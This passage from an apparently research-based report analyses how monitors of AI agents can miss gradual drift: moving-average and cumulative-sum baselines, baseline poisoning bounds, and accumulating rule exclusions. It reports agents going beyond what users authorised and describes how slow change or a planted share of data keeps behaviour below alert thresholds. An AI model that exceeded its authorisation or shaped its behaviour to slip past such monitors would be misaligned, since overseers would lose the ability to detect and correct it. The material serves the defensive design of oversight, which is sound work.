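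Changes in the agent are easy to miss. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also change without any update to the model. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested how well detectors identify which stored memories caused such a shift. On the hardest of three benchmarks, the best general-purpose language model scored an average precision of 0.13, about three times the score of a random ranking. A detector trained on examples of behaviour with and without particular memories did better.

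An agent can also drift within a single task by gradually going beyond what the user authorised. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 episodes of this drift. Language-model judges classified 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign of agent error. This figure is rough, because a related attempt to label the reasons for failure produced agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.085). If it is broadly right, many violations occur in episodes that look successful, so users have little reason to complain, and a baseline built from episodes without complaints would include those violations.

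A monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it. If it reads an agent's written reasoning and a new model writes less of that reasoning down, alerts will fall even though the agent's behaviour is no safer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about such problems. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes more than twenty ways oversight could weaken, and notes that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on.

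Reviewers' standards affect the baseline because reviewers decide which episodes count as harmless. In the running example, 16 alerts a day concern harmful actions. A tired reviewer who catches one in five would label about 13 harmful actions a day as harmless. Those 13 would hardly change an average over 100,000 daily actions. But a detector such as TraceAegis, which checks whether each unit of behaviour has occurred before, might need only one mislabelled example to accept a harmful unit.

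### How a moving average follows a steady change

Suppose a company's coding agents gradually take over more of the work of releasing software. A monitor counts how often they change shared servers, and measures the count in standard deviations of its normal variation. Its baseline is a moving average that gives each new observation 1% of the weight:

new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × new observation

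The monitor raises an alert when an observation is more than 3 standard deviations above the baseline. The count rises by 0.02 standard deviations with each observation.

At first the count rises faster than the baseline, so the gap between them grows. When the gap is g standard deviations, each observation moves the baseline by 0.01 × g. The gap levels off at 2, where the baseline rises as fast as the count, by 0.02 per observation. The monitor never raises an alert because the gap never reaches the threshold of 3. After 1,000 observations the count is 20 standard deviations above its starting point. A fixed baseline would have raised alerts from about the 150th observation.

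This calculation leaves out random variation. If that variation is normally distributed, about 16% of observations would exceed the limit when the gap is 2, compared with 0.13% when nothing is changing, and the company would probably notice. A slower change is harder to see. At 0.005 standard deviations per observation, the gap levels off at 0.5 and about 0.6% of observations exceed the limit, which means six alerts per thousand observations instead of one or two. Each alert looks like an isolated false alarm, even though the count rises by 5 standard deviations over the same thousand observations.

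Some monitors also recalculate the standard deviation from recent data, as Helm and colleagues' adaptive chart does. A trend spreads out the observations in the window, which widens the limits. With a window of 200 observations and no random variation, the newest observation lies about 1.7 recalculated standard deviations above the average, however fast the trend. With random variation, a change of 0.02 per observation would put only about 0.5% of observations over the limit, compared with 16% if the standard deviation were fixed.

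Sudden changes are easier to detect, but only for a while. Helm and colleagues show that once the window contains only data from after a sudden, permanent change, the chart raises alarms no more often than it did before the change. If a team hasn't investigated by then, the alerts will stop even though nobody has resolved the cause.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum detects a slow change by adding up deviations that are too small to raise an alert individually. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the same family of methods for monitoring language models after release. If x is the latest observation's distance above a fixed reference, the running total S is

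new S = max(0, old S + x − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in S, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. When the count rises by 0.02 standard deviations per observation, the first 25 observations add nothing to S. The 26th adds 0.02, the 27th adds 0.04, and S reaches 5.06 at the 47th, when the count has risen by only 0.94 standard deviations.

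This cumulative sum gives an earlier alarm without raising more false alarms. If observations are independent and normally distributed, it raises a false alarm about once in 930 observations when nothing is changing, compared with about once in 740 for the single limit of 3.

The next table shows that the choice of reference matters more than the choice of method. It lists the observation at which each detector would first raise an alarm if there were no random variation.

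| Detector | Change of 0.02 per observation | Change of 0.005 per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3, fixed reference | about 150 | about 600 |
| Limit of 3, moving average | Never | Never |
| Cumulative sum, fixed reference | 47 | 145 |
| Cumulative sum, moving average | 56 | Never |

A cumulative sum that uses a moving average as its reference misses the slower change because the gap between the data and the average stays below the allowance of 0.5. Helm and colleagues make the same point about cumulative sums in general. A cumulative sum with a fixed reference accumulates legitimate changes too, so it raises the false alarms that an adaptive baseline was supposed to prevent.

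An organisation can therefore keep a frozen reference beside the adaptive one. The adaptive baseline handles daily alerts about sudden changes, while a cumulative sum against the frozen reference occasionally prompts a person to judge whether a long-term change is acceptable. If the person approves the change and resets the reference, the steady change of 0.02 will trigger another review after 47 more observations. With one observation a day, that is about eight reviews a year for each drifting quantity, or about 400 for a company that tracks 50 of them.

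Approval can also hide drift. Each of the eight questions concerns a rise of less than one standard deviation, which is easy to accept, but accepting all eight permits a rise of more than seven. The reviewer therefore needs to see how far behaviour has moved from the original reference as well as from the last approved one. Even then, any harm that was already common in the period the original reference came from will look normal.

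A frozen reference can also describe the behaviour an organisation wants rather than past behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares each prompt in a coding session with a small set of texts that represent good and bad behaviour. The choice of texts affected its accuracy more than the choice of language representation or scoring formula. Such a reference does not move with recent behaviour, but it depends heavily on whoever writes the texts. Because the system scores the user's prompts, it could also miss an agent that responds unacceptably to an ordinary request.

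### Limiting what a baseline can learn

Robust statistics reduce the influence of unusual observations on a baseline. If an agent deletes 10 files on each of nine days and 110 on the tenth, the mean is 20 but the median is still 10. The median absolute deviation, the median distance of observations from their median, is a similarly stable measure of spread.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, applied this idea to a detector that learned the main patterns of traffic on an American research network and flagged traffic that did not fit them. An unrealistically well-informed attacker could increase the original detector's miss rate about tenfold, to 38%, by planting traffic that raised average volumes by 10%. The researchers replaced the detector's measure of spread with the median absolute deviation and set its threshold from similarly robust estimates. The new detector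 withstood planted traffic much better and performed about as well as the original on clean data.

Rubinstein and colleagues' results are less informative about gradual change. For their test over many weeks, they had to simulate traffic with a constant overall pattern, because the real network changed too much for the original detector to work consistently from week to week. They acknowledge that a detector that learns from changing data cannot distinguish harmless drift from deliberate contamination. Using a median protects against a minority of bad observations, but the median still shifts if most observations do.

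Robust estimates can also cause false alarms when agents do something new but legitimate. If 10% of episodes use a new tool, a median-based baseline will treat them as outliers, even if the company approved the tool long ago. The monitor will keep flagging these episodes until the tool becomes common or someone adds an exclusion.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker could move a baseline. Their detector averages past observations and flags anything more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that average. If the average starts with n observations and keeps them all, i new ones can move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it drops an old observation for each new one, i new ones can move it by i/n radii. For a baseline of 1,000 observations, a shift of three radii therefore takes at least 19,000 new observations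 if the detector keeps the old ones, but only 3,000 if it drops them.

The full memory is safer because each new observation counts for less, but this also means it adapts slowly to legitimate changes. After a year of records, a new practice might take another year to make up half of the average.

Kloft and Laskov found a much stronger limit when the attacker supplies only a share v of the data. The expected shift is then at most v / (1 − v) radii, however long the attack lasts. A share of 5% can move the baseline by about 0.05 radii, and a share of 20% by 0.25. By this formula, an attacker would have to supply between 5% and 15% of a site's traffic to carry out any of 20 kinds of web attack. In a simulation, one of these attacks failed just below the predicted share and succeeded just above it.

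An organisation could apply this result by capping each agent's share of the records in a shared baseline, since an agent that produces 30% of them could move the baseline by 0.43 radii. The cap would limit the effect of a hostile minority. But the formula assumes that ordinary behaviour stays centred on the same point, so the cap would give no protection when a model update changes every agent at once.

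Kloft and Laskov also propose holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, while the operator measures the false-alarm rate. If the rate is too high, the system stops learning and returns to an earlier safe version. This works well when a rise in false alarms signals tampering. With agents, the rise may come from legitimate work, as when adding one tool raised LumiMAS's false-alarm rate from 25% to 89%. The defence would then freeze a baseline that needed updating.

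A simpler safeguard limits how fast the baseline can move. In the earlier example, if the moving average can rise by no more than 0.01 standard deviations per observation, it can't keep up with a change of 0.02 per observation, and the monitor raises an alert at about the 270th observation instead of never. A change of 0.005 per observation still goes unnoticed. The limit also prolongs false alarms after a legitimate jump. If a new tool raises the count by 5 standard deviations overnight, the monitor would raise about 200 alerts before the baseline caught up, compared with about 50 without the limit.

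Having a person approve each update avoids some of these false alarms, because that person may know the company introduced the tool on purpose. To make approval more than a formality, the system could list the kinds of action the old baseline would flag and the new one would accept. It could also run the new baseline on known harmful episodes to check that it still catches them. These steps take time, and people may approve baseline updates as readily as they approve an agent's commands.

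### How exclusions accumulate

Written rules do not learn from data, so they have no moving baseline, but people edit them, usually to stop false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of edits to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules that many organisations base their own rules on. Their program examined 8,234 revisions of 2,355 rules and counted an exclusion as added when a revision made a rule ignore more than before without detecting anything new.

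Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the increase in exclusions.

The researchers estimate that 89.9% of exclusions were still in force one year after they were added, and 86.7% after three years. About three quarters of the removals happened within the first year.

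Each exclusion could still be sensible. One rule raised an alert when someone deleted an important scheduled task in Windows. Microsoft's antivirus program deletes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so every upgrade caused a false alarm. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts and explained why in a comment. Avoiding false alarms seems to have been a common motive. Phrases such as "false positive" appeared in 30.9% of the maintainers' notes that the researchers could match to a new exclusion, compared with 3.0% of the notes for revisions that neither added nor removed one.

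Coverage can shrink too far even if every exclusion was worthwhile when added. Suppose an exclusion for a backup program prevents ten false alerts a day, at $10 each, and hides harm that costs $20 a day on average. It saves the company a net $80 a day. When the company replaces the program, the exclusion stops saving anything but still costs $20 a day. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that nobody notices because people usually review a rule in response to an alert it has raised, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider it.

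Exclusions in different rules can also combine to leave a gap. Narrowing one rule does little harm if a second rule catches the same behaviour. But if the second rule's maintainer also narrows it, relying on the first, both rules may miss the behaviour.

One example is a rule that detects programs loading a Windows component for managing backup copies of a disk. Backup software loads it routinely, and ransomware loads it before encrypting files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain, and someone replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 the rule began to ignore everything in the standard folders for installed programs. According to a comment, users should replace this exclusion with the specific programs they run, but the public version had not changed three and a half years later.

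Maintainers did not seem to reconsider exclusions sooner when a rule was the collection's only protection against a particular attack technique. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 86% for rules with overlapping coverage. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), though with only eight removals in the smaller group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

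### What public rules can show

SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so they may add more exclusions than any single company would need. A company that uses the rules may also remove exclusions or add its own. The study therefore measures what companies inherit from the public collection, not how their own rules change. It also cannot show whether any exclusion led to a missed attack, or which exclusions are mistakes, since that depends on what software a company runs.

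The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the detected exclusions that could be judged, which implies about 1,360 real additions instead of 1,642. In 22.5% of the whole sample, the edit alone did not show whether the rule had become narrower. Other errors made the imbalance between additions and withdrawals look smaller. For example, when a maintainer replaced several specific exclusions with one broad one, the program counted a withdrawal even though the rule now ignored more. The large imbalance is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio.

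None of the rules monitored AI agents, but the same process could affect rules that do. When a developer writes an allow rule for a coding agent, the rule also removes the prompts that might lead the developer to reconsider it. The use of such rules among Claude Code users was growing quickly in 2026.

### Expiry dates and review by consequence

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that someone has to decide to keep it. They did not test this. The argument for it is that an exclusion can stop being useful without anyone noticing, while its drawbacks remain.

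Expiry helps only if people let some exclusions lapse. Suppose a team adds four exclusions a week and each expires after six months. If the team renews every one, after three years it will have 624 in force and 24 to review each week, which is more work without better coverage. If it renews only half at each review, the number in force levels off at about 208, with eight to review each week.

The team can make better decisions about exclusions if the monitor silently counts the events each one suppresses. An exclusion that has suppressed nothing for six months is probably safe to remove, because removing it would cause few new alerts. If an exclusion has suppressed 300 events, all from one program, the team can narrow it to that program. A monitor that blocks actions should warn the team before an exclusion expires, because otherwise a legitimate job could stop in the middle of the night.

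Reviewing the most consequential exclusions first reduces the work further. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran rank exclusions that name a file or folder by how much they cover and how easily an attacker could exploit them. They recommend starting with the 657 of 5,336 that were both broad and easy to exploit, and leaving alone another 984 that were narrow and required special privileges to exploit. Nobody has yet shown that this order finds more harmful exclusions than a random one would, although the researchers did find a maintainer who had replaced five loosely written exclusions with three precise ones without prompting.

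For agents, the ranking should also include the largest loss an excluded action could cause and whether another safeguard would stop it. An exclusion that lets an agent delete files anywhere should expire within days, even if it has never caused a problem, while one that lets it read any file in its project can last for years. An organisation could test both remedies by assigning expiry dates to a random half of its exclusions, then comparing how many planted harmful actions each half lets through and how much review time it takes.
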